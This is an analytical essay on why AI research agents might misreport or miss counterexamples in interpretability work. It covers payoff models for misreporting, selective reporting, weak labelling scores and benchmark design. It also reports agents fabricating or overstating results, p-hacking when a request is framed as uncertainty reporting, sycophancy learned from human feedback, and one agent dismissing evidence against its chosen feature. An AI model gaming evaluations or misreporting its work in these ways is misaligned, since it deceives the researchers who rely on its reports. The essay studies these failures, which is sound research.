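A simple model shows how these rewards could interact. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that an agent has tested an explanation and knows it to be false. Reporting the refutation pays $r$ (a payment, unrelated to the reporting probabilities $r_-$ and $r_+$ used earlier). An accepted explanation pays 1. If the agent submits the false explanation anyway, a reviewer catches it with probability $q$, and the agent then loses $L$. On average, submitting it pays

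$$(1 - q) - qL = 1 - q(1 + L)$$

Misreporting pays better than honesty when this exceeds $r$, which is the case when

$$q < \frac{1 - r}{1 + L}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, the threshold is $0.8/2 = 0.4$, so reviewers would have to catch at least 40% of false explanations to remove the advantage of misreporting. Raising $r$ to 0.8 lowers the threshold to 10%. Keeping $r$ at 0.2 and raising the penalty $L$ to 3 lowers it to 20%.

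The BadScientist figure gives a rough idea of how low $q$ could be. If reviewers accept 82% of fabricated papers, they stop 18%. Rewards would then favour misreporting at $r = 0.2$ but not at $r = 0.8$. That 18% is close to a worst case, since the agents set out to fool the reviewers and 82% was the highest acceptance rate in the study.

The model holds $q$ fixed, but $q$ may fall as agents produce more papers. Liu and colleagues model this with authors, who choose between work aimed at acceptance and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers, who choose between careful checking and a quick look for signs of quality. Let $x$ be the share of authors aiming at acceptance and $y$ the share of reviews that are quick. The extra payoff from aiming at acceptance is $\alpha + \beta y$, and the extra payoff from reviewing quickly is $\gamma + \kappa x$.

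If $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, authors do better by aiming at acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick. Reviewers have a similar threshold, because a large number of low-effort papers makes careful checking more burdensome. Careful reviewing and exploratory work support each other when the shares of quick reviews and acceptance-seeking authors are both below their thresholds. When both shares are above, quick reviewing and acceptance-seeking reinforce each other, and nobody gains by changing alone. Liu and colleagues derive the conditions for this trap but use illustrative inputs, so the model cannot show that any conference is in it.

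### Why run the test at all

So far the agent already knew that its explanation was false. Usually it would have to pay for a test to find out, in computing time or in effort it could spend elsewhere. Let the test cost $c$ and always give the right answer, and let the explanation be true with probability $p$. Assume that reviewers never reject a true explanation. The test is then worth

$$V = (1 - p)\,\max\bigl(0,\; r - [1 - q(1 + L)]\bigr) - c$$

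Testing an explanation increases the agent's reward only if the explanation is false and reporting the refutation is rewarded more than submitting the explanation would have been. If the explanation is true, the agent submits it with or without the test.

Take $p = 0.4$, $q = 0.3$ and $L = 1$. A false explanation then gets an average reward of 0.4. With $r = 0.2$, the agent would submit the explanation whatever the test showed, so running the test would lose it $c$ and gain it nothing. With $r = 0.8$, the agent gains 0.4 in the 60% of cases where the explanation is false, so the test is worth running if $c$ is below 0.24.

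If an agent is rewarded only for explanations and not penalised for being wrong, $r$ and $L$ are both zero. A false explanation then earns $1 - q$, which is never less than the zero that a refutation earns. $V$ is therefore $-c$ however good the reviewers are, so the agent has no reason to run a test that could refute its explanation, even if $c$ is very small.

Real agents do run such tests. For example, when Claude Opus 5 discovered that its first "cat" feature was tracking letters, it went back to the dictionary and found a better one. A refutation is useful to an agent that can still find a replacement, even if the refutation itself earns no reward. The formula covers this case if $r$ is replaced with the expected value of continuing the search. A penalty can have a similar effect. With $r = 0$ and $L = 1$, a test that takes little enough effort is worth running once reviewers catch more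 than half of false explanations.

Both of these give the agent a reason to find refutations but no reason to report them. It can test rigorously, discard four candidate explanations and submit the fifth without mentioning the others. The prospect of a replacement also doesn't help when none exists, as when the feature has no clear meaning or the behaviour has no compact circuit, and a refutation would count most against the decomposition in these cases.

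### What selective reporting does to readers

Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. Suppose that agents propose 100 explanations, of which 40 are true. A test supports 90% of the true explanations and wrongly supports 20% of the false ones. It therefore supports $36 + 12 = 48$ explanations and counts against the other 52. The table shows what readers see under three reporting rules. Under the third rule, an agent may run up to three independent tests of each explanation and, if it gets a supporting result, reports only that result.

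| Reporting rule | Supporting results shown | Contrary results shown | Shown results that support | Supported explanations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48 | 52 | 48% | 75% |
| All supporting results, a quarter of contrary ones | 48 | 13 | 79% | 75% |
| One success from up to three tries | 69 | 31 | 69% | 58% |

Leaving out three quarters of the contrary results misleads readers about the method, though it does not make any one supported explanation less trustworthy. Under either of the first two rules, 36 of the 48 supported explanations are true. But a reader who knew the test's error rates and believed that everything had been reported would infer from the reported success rate of 79% that about 84% of all the explanations tested were true, when the real figure is 40%. In interpretability, the success rate of explanations is part of the evidence that networks divide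 into features and circuits at all, so this reader would also overestimate the evidence for that decomposition.

Repeated tries make the individual explanations less trustworthy. A true explanation passes at least one of three tests 99.9% of the time, and a false one does so $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$ of the time. That gives about 40 true and 29 false explanations with a success to report. With ten tries, the share that are true falls to about 43%, barely higher than it would be without testing.

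*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how this happens in research that uses language models. A researcher gets no effect from the first prompt, rewords it, changes the output format or the temperature (a setting for how random the outputs are), and reports only the configuration that worked. Circuit research offers similar choices, such as which ablation to use. But successive tries on the same model and texts are not fully independent, so three tries would usually do less damage than the table suggests.

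### Whether agents respond to the payoff

The payoff model assumes that an agent knows the payoffs, compares them and chooses the larger. A language model receives no reward while it does research, but rewards can affect its behaviour through earlier training or through instructions about how someone will judge the result. The selective-reporting calculation doesn't depend on either, because it applies equally when agents report everything honestly and someone else, or a scoring rule, discards the failures. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work making the same point about human science, where selection by publication can spread weak methods without deliberate misconduct.

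Agent Laboratory's behaviour fits the second account better. Luo and colleagues gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that made one of them look worse. When the task description listed a particular measure first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it looked worse. An agent trying to look good would have reported the other measure in those 10. Yet the system's scoring rule did favour candidates with good test results.

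*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the assumption. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and told them that the results would be graded on the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Both agents started with ambitious positive claims and gave them up when experiments failed. One agent overturned its main claim by running a comparison with a rival method. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story.

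Reporting the failures did not earn the agents good reviews. The papers' original authors rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had good reason to. One agent, for example, had tried a handful of signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to gaming the reward, since it let the agent finish. The agents may also have expected reviewers to catch any overclaiming, in which case the model would predict honesty. The study had only five runs, including two pilots and a check with a different model.

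Other evidence suggests that agents do overstate their results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Goodfire describes its agents as "biased toward optimism", citing one that called an F1 score of 0.5 (1 is perfect) "meaningful signal", but doesn't report how often this happened. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Incompetence could explain that rate as easily as incentives could.

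In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told two agents to analyse the same American health survey and to make defensible choices. They told one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no association. Both agents reported the result they were told to show. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second found that scores were 0.005 points higher for the same 10 units (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

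The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the second interval contains the first estimate. The second agent's null result came from an analysis too imprecise to rule out the first agent's finding. Agents can evidently supply a weak refutation on request as well as a weak explanation, so a higher $r$ could produce more bad refutations unless someone checks them. The experiment shows only that agents follow an instruction about which answer to find. None of these studies gave agents the same evidence and varied only the reward for a refutation.

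## How counterexamples are missed or misread

An agent can miss or misread a contrary result even when it has nothing to gain from a favourable one. It may be biased, or it may lack skill, in which case it should miss or misread supporting results too. Some standard tests also rarely produce a contrary result, no matter who runs them.

### How a label gets its score

In automated labelling, software runs the language model on a large collection of texts, records how strongly the feature activates on each token, and selects texts that activate it strongly. Another language model reads these texts and writes a label, such as "words about baking". A scoring model then receives the label and other texts, without the recorded activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The labelling score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

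Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the scoring model predicts a strength for each token, and the score is based on the correlation between predictions and recordings:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

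Here $a_t$ is the recorded strength on token $t$, $p_t$ is the predicted strength, and the bars mark averages. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so most researchers now use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether each text contains a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, software marks some tokens in each text, and the scoring model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Researchers can then report the result as an AUC, as in the probing studies.

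EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its open-source pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. The $1,300 works out to less than a tenth of a cent per feature, which leaves little money to search for texts on which each label fails.

### Why a label that is too broad can score well

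Suppose a feature activates only on texts about baking bread, and the labelling model labels it "cooking". The label fits every text the model was given, because baking bread is a form of cooking. The table shows how the label performs on six invented test texts.

| Text | Is the feature active? | Prediction from "cooking" |
|---|---|---|
| Knead the dough and leave it to rise. | Yes | Yes |
| The sourdough needs ten more minutes in the oven. | Yes | Yes |
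| The committee postponed its vote until March. | No | No |
| The midfielder will miss the rest of the season. | No | No |
| Simmer the lentils until they are soft. | No | Yes |
| Dress the tomatoes with oil and salt. | No | Yes |

The label "cooking" gets a perfect AUC of 1 when the test has only the bread, committee and football texts. Adding the lentil and tomato texts lowers the AUC to 0.75, because the label can't separate them from the bread texts. If the lentil and tomato texts were the only inactive ones, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

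Random sampling rarely produces such near misses. If 1% of the texts that leave the feature inactive are about cooking, "cooking" has an expected AUC of 0.995, against 1 for "baking bread". A sample of 50 inactive texts would contain no near misses about 60% of the time. Their absence can only help labels that are too broad, so the test gives those labels an advantage even if the scoring model is unbiased and makes no mistakes.

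Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tried to fix this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook that a feature may respond to several unrelated things. To test explanations, they chose inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones, which in the bread example would favour the sentence about lentils over the one about the committee. These sentences falsified explanations more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods.

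Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how the labels are written. They split each explanation into separate components, so a feature that responds to two things can have a description for each, and they used a tree-based search to revise the explanation repeatedly. Both changes improved the explanations. Agents such as SAGE, which Tan and colleagues cite, extend labelling by running interactive experiments on the feature. A method that revises a label until it passes needs new near misses for the final score, because otherwise the score partly measures how well the method fitted the label to texts it had already seen.

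Near misses can also separate a concept from the words that usually accompany it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning because they respond more to reasoning than to other text. Reasoning often comes with stock phrases, so a feature that responds only to those phrases would pass the same comparison. The researchers inserted tokens to test whether they alone could activate a feature, and used a language model to help find counterexamples. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue over the varied content of reasoning, because the cue takes fewer features to represent.

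The ICML version of this work, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes counterexamples made by taking the reasoning texts that most strongly activated a feature and altering them so that they suppressed it. Steering with the features also barely changed benchmark results, though that study was small. The models may still have features for reasoning, but these results show that a researcher can select a feature by comparing two kinds of text, give it an ambitious label and have good scores to support that label without testing whether it is accurate.

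### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested the labelling score itself in a paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Others had random embeddings too, or used the weights Pythia's developers saved before training.

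To include a case in which labelling ought to fail, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the labels and made the predictions.

On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise were close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar for the two networks. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower, so there the fuzzing score does distinguish trained from random networks to some extent.

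Random networks can have features with accurate labels because text is already sparse: any particular word or subject appears in only a few places. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions, which we can write as $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers seemed to preserve this structure or even add to it. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

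A label for such a feature can be entirely correct. If the feature activates on the word "Tuesday", then "the word Tuesday" deserves a high score, though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. To look for a difference that the scores had not shown, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds to a single token has $H = 0$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds equally to eight tokens has $H = 3$. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. $H$ is only a rough guide to abstraction, because it was also high for the meaningless noise.

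Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it's more likely if the claim is true than if it's false. If 80% of features would score well in a trained network and 80% in a random one, a high score is no reason to think that training produced the feature. An agent could compute these scores correctly for every feature in a dictionary and still miss evidence against the decomposition because of the choice of test, and better labelling would not help.

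Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one family of models, mostly with one SAE design. Bricken and colleagues found that labelling scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are. So a comparison on one kind of model or data can't replace a comparison on another. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely checking against random networks, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares SAEs with random baselines.

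### Agents that write their own tests

A research agent can write the near misses that a fixed pipeline lacks. *SAEScientist-Bench* measures how well agents do this. In each task, the agent sends up to 64 texts at a time to a tool that returns either the most active features or the strengths of features the agent names. The agent chooses when to stop testing and submit one feature. Tan and colleagues ran ten agent configurations three times on each of 20 tasks, which covered 17 concepts in two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT.

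They compared each submission with a reference feature, taken from a public database or chosen through a curation procedure. For selectivity, they used eight texts that express the concept, eight near misses and four unrelated texts, and calculated

$$100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)$$

For steering, they had the model answer 20 instructions while they steered it with the feature, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept came through. The steering score is

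$$100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_f - \max(T_0,\, T_r)}{4}\right)$$

where $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature, $T_0$ without steering and $T_r$ with a random direction of the same size.

Kimi K3 had the highest selectivity score of any agent, 92.91, compared with 98.92 for the reference features. These scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.965 and 0.995. The gap may overstate the agents' shortfall, because the curators had checked the reference features on the same texts that Tan and colleagues used for scoring. The gap was much larger for steering, where the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47 and the reference features scored 57.75.

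The steering gap is not evidence that agents ignore refutations. Their only experimental tool measured activations, so they could not find out that a feature steered badly. The comparison was also uneven, because Tan and colleagues set the steering strength for the features the agents chose with a procedure that tried to avoid broken output, while the reference features kept preset strengths.

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents frequently misinterpret their measurements, but they give examples rather than a count. Claude Opus 5 accepted a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to the English translation than to the Portuguese original. The feature later scored 41.7 for selectivity and zero for steering. The same model correctly rejected a "cat" feature on similar evidence, so this looks like a misreading, and one case can't show whether such errors are biased in a particular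 direction.

A lack of skill is a less likely explanation for how GLM-5.2 treated a counterexample in its search for clinical symptoms. It rejected one candidate for responding to hospital administration and pharmacology as well as symptoms, and another for not responding to a sore throat. It dropped a third that responded more strongly to a customer's complaint about a damaged product than to a patient's symptoms. GLM-5.2 could evidently design controls and act on them. Yet it kept a fourth that responded strongly to a patient without symptoms, and called that response negligible.

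That looks like a double standard in favour of the chosen feature. But GLM-5.2 may have chosen the fourth candidate only because it was the best of a poor set and the task required a submission. This would justify submitting the feature, but not calling the response negligible. Tan and colleagues' account does not show whether GLM-5.2 would have dismissed a strong response that favoured a rival as readily.

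Opus 5 tested the reference feature directly and then submitted something else in 27 of its 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in nine of its 60. Sonnet 5 never tested the reference feature in 21 runs where it appeared in the search results, and Opus 5 did the same in five. An agent might pass over a good candidate after testing it because it lacks skill and misses favourable evidence too. It might also do so because it prefers a feature it chose early, and evidence for a rival counts against that feature.

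Among the models that could be matched, benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability. This is consistent with skill explaining the scores, although more capable models could also be less biased. Models that resumed searching more often did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash resumed searching for candidates after testing some in 88.3% of its runs and came sixth overall, while Kimi K3 did so in 16.7% and came first.

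Whether a text counts as a counterexample can depend on how the experimenter combines the feature's activations across tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's "Portuguese" feature reached 5.56 on one token of an English sentence that listed Portuguese words, but peaked at 2.96 on a Portuguese sentence about keeping a document safe. The English sentence is a counterexample if each text is scored by its highest activation. Tan and colleagues instead averaged the three strongest tokens, which gave 1.85 for the English and 2.60 for the Portuguese, and the feature's AUC rose from 0.969 to 1. Averaging makes sense for a language, which runs through a whole sentence, but it could hide a real failure when a concept normally appears in a single word.

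### A refutation that nobody noticed

In the "cat" case, Opus 5 concluded that its first candidate feature tracked letters and chose another. This seemed like a good outcome, and Tan and colleagues also say that the first feature tracks letters, but their own data contain evidence against that explanation too.

The rejected feature is number 19127 in the layer-9 dictionary. While searching for Portuguese, Kimi K3 came across the feature with that number in the same layer. Kimi K3 measured a response of 35.33 on an English passage about buying fruit and vegetables at a market, and 39.75 on a Spanish version. Neither passage contains the letters "cat", yet both responses are higher than the 32.92 Opus 5 had measured on a sentence about a sleeping cat. The feature probably responds to something much more general than those letters.

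Opus 5 was still right to reject "cat", but the replacement explanation failed. "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter" had made it convincing, and no one had tested it on texts without the letters "cat". Opus 5 had little reason to keep testing this feature, since its task was to find a cat feature and it had found a better one. Kimi K3 had the contrary measurements but was looking for something else. Each run treated the feature as a candidate to reject, so the evidence about what it does stayed split between the two investigations.

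### Counterexamples that cost points

Tan and colleagues' benchmark can also give a lower score to an agent that rejects a feature because of a counterexample. When looking for a feature for property listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a candidate because it also responded to advertisements for things other than housing. Kimi K3 accepted that candidate, which had an AUC of 1 on the benchmark's texts, compared with 0.917 for the one Sol and Grok preferred. It also had a slightly larger steering effect. More of the model's outputs broke down with it (52.5% against 32.5%), but the headline score does not count this.

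The reference features have counterexamples of their own. Sol measured the reference feature for Portuguese alongside the one it eventually submitted:

| Text | Reference feature | Sol's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 6.62 |
| English passage about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 0.00 |

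The reference feature responded most strongly to English. Claude Opus 4.8 found another problem, which was that the feature responded more strongly to a French passage about Brazil (45.58) than to a passage in Portuguese (10.02). The benchmark's controls contain no French. The feature's highest response to any control was 13.0, just below its lowest response to a Portuguese sentence in the benchmark, 14.4, so it has a perfect selectivity score. Sol's feature also has a perfect score.

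Sol's feature also steered slightly better, with 88.75 against 85.00. It nevertheless scored only 64.24 overall, while the reference feature scored 95.00. The difference comes from the third part of the score, which ranks features by how strongly they respond to Portuguese compared with the rest of the dictionary:

$$100 \times \frac{2\,r_{ref}}{r_f + r_{ref}} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times 13}{642.6 + 13} \approx 3.97$$

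Here $r_{ref}$ and $r_f$ are the average ranks of the reference feature and the submitted feature. A feature that responds weakly may be a poor choice as the model's main representation of a language, so the low rank is a fair criticism. But Sol got no credit for avoiding a feature that responds to English descriptions of Portuguese, and would have scored 95.00 by submitting that feature.

### Published explanations as the answer key

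The problem is more direct when an agent's score depends on agreement with published work. Haklay and colleagues had their agent describe the components of six circuits, then asked GPT-5 to match each description to one in the original paper. The agent got a point if GPT-5 chose the published description of the same component.

Suppose the published descriptions are right for a share $\pi$ of a circuit's components. An agent that repeats them all scores 100%, while an agent that is right about every component scores only $\pi$ if the judge matches each of its corrections to some other description. In a circuit of 14 heads with one wrong published label, the fully correct agent would then score 13 out of 14, or about 93%. If the judge instead matches a correction to the description it corrects, the agent gets the same credit as it would for repeating the error.

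The "previous-token" head that matched its label in only 42% of ordinary texts comes from a published circuit of this size in Pythia-160M, where it was the only head in its group. The 42% figure is enough to question the label as a general description, but the head may still behave more regularly on the Mary-and-John sentences, which the original researchers set out to explain. A score that records only agreement or disagreement can't record that a head "usually attends elsewhere in ordinary text".

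Another of the six circuits has 40 heads that the original paper calls "value fetchers". The model is given sentences that put objects in boxes and must then name what one box contains. The value fetchers are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. When Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time. The rate was only 2% for one head and 90% for another. Some heads with low rates may still contribute weakly to the same job, but an agent would get full marks for describing all 40 as value fetchers and could lose points for reporting the exceptions.

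Haklay and colleagues also compared the agent with a simpler baseline, in which the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in a single pass. The two did about equally well. Perhaps the agent's extra tests seldom led to a better description, which would be a failure of skill. But the scoring can also hide an improvement, because an agent gets no credit for tests that correct the published account. Haklay and colleagues stress that the agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the baseline could not do.

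Memory adds to the problem, because both the agent and the judge could recall the Mary-and-John circuit. During the investigations, Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of the reports would have had little reason to suspect recall. Its descriptions of the circuit were imperfect, however, which suggests it was not simply reciting the paper. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but its guess at the mechanism was broadly similar to them. An agent that begins with the published answer in mind could easily show confirmation bias when results contradict that answer.

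To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}$$

As $\alpha$ was raised from 0 to 1, accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit hardly changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply, for both the agent and the single-pass baseline. Because accuracy fell, memory can't account for the whole performance. Accuracy may have held steady up to 0.7 because Claude was relying on memory while the evidence deteriorated, or because the evidence was still readable.

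In one sentence, the name mover head gave 0.87 of its attention to the right name. By a rough calculation, at $\alpha = 0.7$ about 0.26 stays on the name and about 0.61 moves to a random word. Anyone looking at that sentence alone would pick the wrong word. But if the shuffling differs between sentences, the right name will keep reappearing while the wrong words vary, so the pattern is still visible across ten examples.

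The noise test does not show whether the agent noticed that its evidence had become unreliable. The outcome was agreement with the published roles, so a report that the results were too inconsistent to support any description would have counted as a failure. The agent's instructions also demanded a unified hypothesis. (A later section deals with tasks that allow no null answer.)

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that does not need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped pairs of heads and checked whether swaps within a proposed group changed the predictions less than swaps between groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28.

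On a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, while the published grouping scored 0.16. An agent can therefore get a higher score by improving on the literature, although picking the best of several runs exaggerates how well the agent usually does. The measure covers only the grouping, so an agent that correctly groups three heads but describes them falsely gets the same score as if its description were true.

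## Sycophancy towards the person who asked

Research agents usually work for someone who hopes for a particular answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, could therefore lead an agent to under-report evidence against a feature or circuit even when its tests are sound.

### How a model learns to agree

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward in further training. In the standard version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ so that

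$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Training on human ratings can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose between two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and prefer the agreeing one 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. Developers also penalise the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour, with a strength $k$. If the model used to agree half of the time, it does best under this objective by agreeing with odds of $e^{0.20/k}$ to 1. With $k = 0.1$, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees 88% of the time.

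*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and Korbak, 2024) checked whether people had ranked sycophantic answers above others in an existing set of human preference data. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the study found that assistants trained on human feedback shifted their answers to match a user's stated belief, partly because the preference data rewarded agreement over correctness.

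Sycophancy still appears in later measurements, at rates that vary by subject. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). These rates are weak evidence about research, because someone asking about a relationship gives the model little evidence that could contradict them, whereas a research agent has its own measurements to go by.

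### What the requester expects of a circuit

The request "find the circuit for sarcasm" presupposes that the model has one. But the model may not recognise sarcasm at all, or it may respond to something that often accompanies sarcasm, such as exaggerated praise. It may also use so many components to recognise sarcasm that no small subset does the task. In all of these cases, a good answer would reject the premise.

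An agent inclined to agree with the person who asked can take the easier option of collecting sarcastic reviews full of exaggerated praise, showing that ablating three heads hurts the model's performance on them, and reporting a sarcasm circuit. Every number in that report could be accurate even if the heads respond to exaggerated praise rather than sarcasm. Testing sincere reviews with the same kind of praise would expose that mistake, but the request gives the agent no reason to do so.

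Requesters can also apply more pressure by saying which layer they think is responsible, handing over a published account and asking for confirmation, or telling the agent to pick the analysis that best supports their view. Researchers have tested these kinds of pressure on agents, but on statistical and social-science tasks, so the results apply to interpretability only by analogy.

### Stating a belief

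Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents were Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT 5.5. Both had the survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had analysed for an earlier study. Each agent carried out the study 20 times, from planning the analysis to writing the conclusion. With a neutral prompt, most of their estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex in 3.

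The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the agent it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimated effect changed from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, both increases well within chance. The difference between human teams had been larger, with an average of −0.013 for teams with anti-immigration views and −0.001 for neutral teams.

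The safer reading of Alizadeh and colleagues' results is that the belief did little. They say it changed the agents' methods (Claude Code included more countries, for example, and Codex used more elaborate models), but none of the individual changes was statistically detectable. The prompt also assigned the belief to the agent, whereas a sycophantic agent would be responding to its user's belief. Fa and Culjak's agents did report what they were told to, but they had received an instruction about the result itself.

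### Telling the agent which result to choose

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested instructions of that kind in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* They gave two coding agents the data from four published political-science studies that had found no effect or almost none. Their prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result.

Balani and Panda report that the agents' estimates held steady under ordinary prompts. When asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they worked systematically through different versions of the analysis and inflated their estimates, most of all where the study's design left them the most freedom.

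This framing probably works because it resembles good practice. A researcher may reasonably want an upper bound, the largest effect that any defensible analysis would give. That number is misleading only when someone presents it as the estimate. An interpretability researcher could just as reasonably ask how well a circuit performs under the most favourable defensible ablation. For the Mary-and-John circuit, they would learn very little from the answer, because the circuit's score depends so heavily on the ablation.

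Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents a similar instruction on the immigration data, telling them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share that were significantly negative, and so supported the hypothesis, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

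Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six results to be significantly negative. Only 8 plans did so under the new instruction. The paper attributes the change in verdicts to the omission of these rules, but its counts only partly support this explanation. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the new instruction, 18 runs supported it but only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported it.

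Having a rule evidently gave little protection once the agent knew which answer to select. The number of plans with demanding rules based on counting significant results fell from 6 to 2, and in one run the agent introduced a more lenient rule after the results were in. An agent that writes its own rule after reading the request can write one that the preferred answer will pass.

Codex appears to have resisted the instruction, but its share of significantly positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The paper takes this drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, since the instruction favoured negative effects. However, a search for supporting results would also tend to produce fewer contrary ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be chance, and 20 runs are too few to tell.

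Asher and colleagues found inflated estimates where Alizadeh and colleagues found stable ones. The disagreement may come partly from what each team counted. In the immigration study, the researchers pooled every regression that an agent ran. An agent could run the same 50 regressions under both prompts and base its conclusion on the most favourable one. The pooled results would then be the same under both prompts, but the estimate that a reader remembers would be inflated.

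### Giving the agent the published answer

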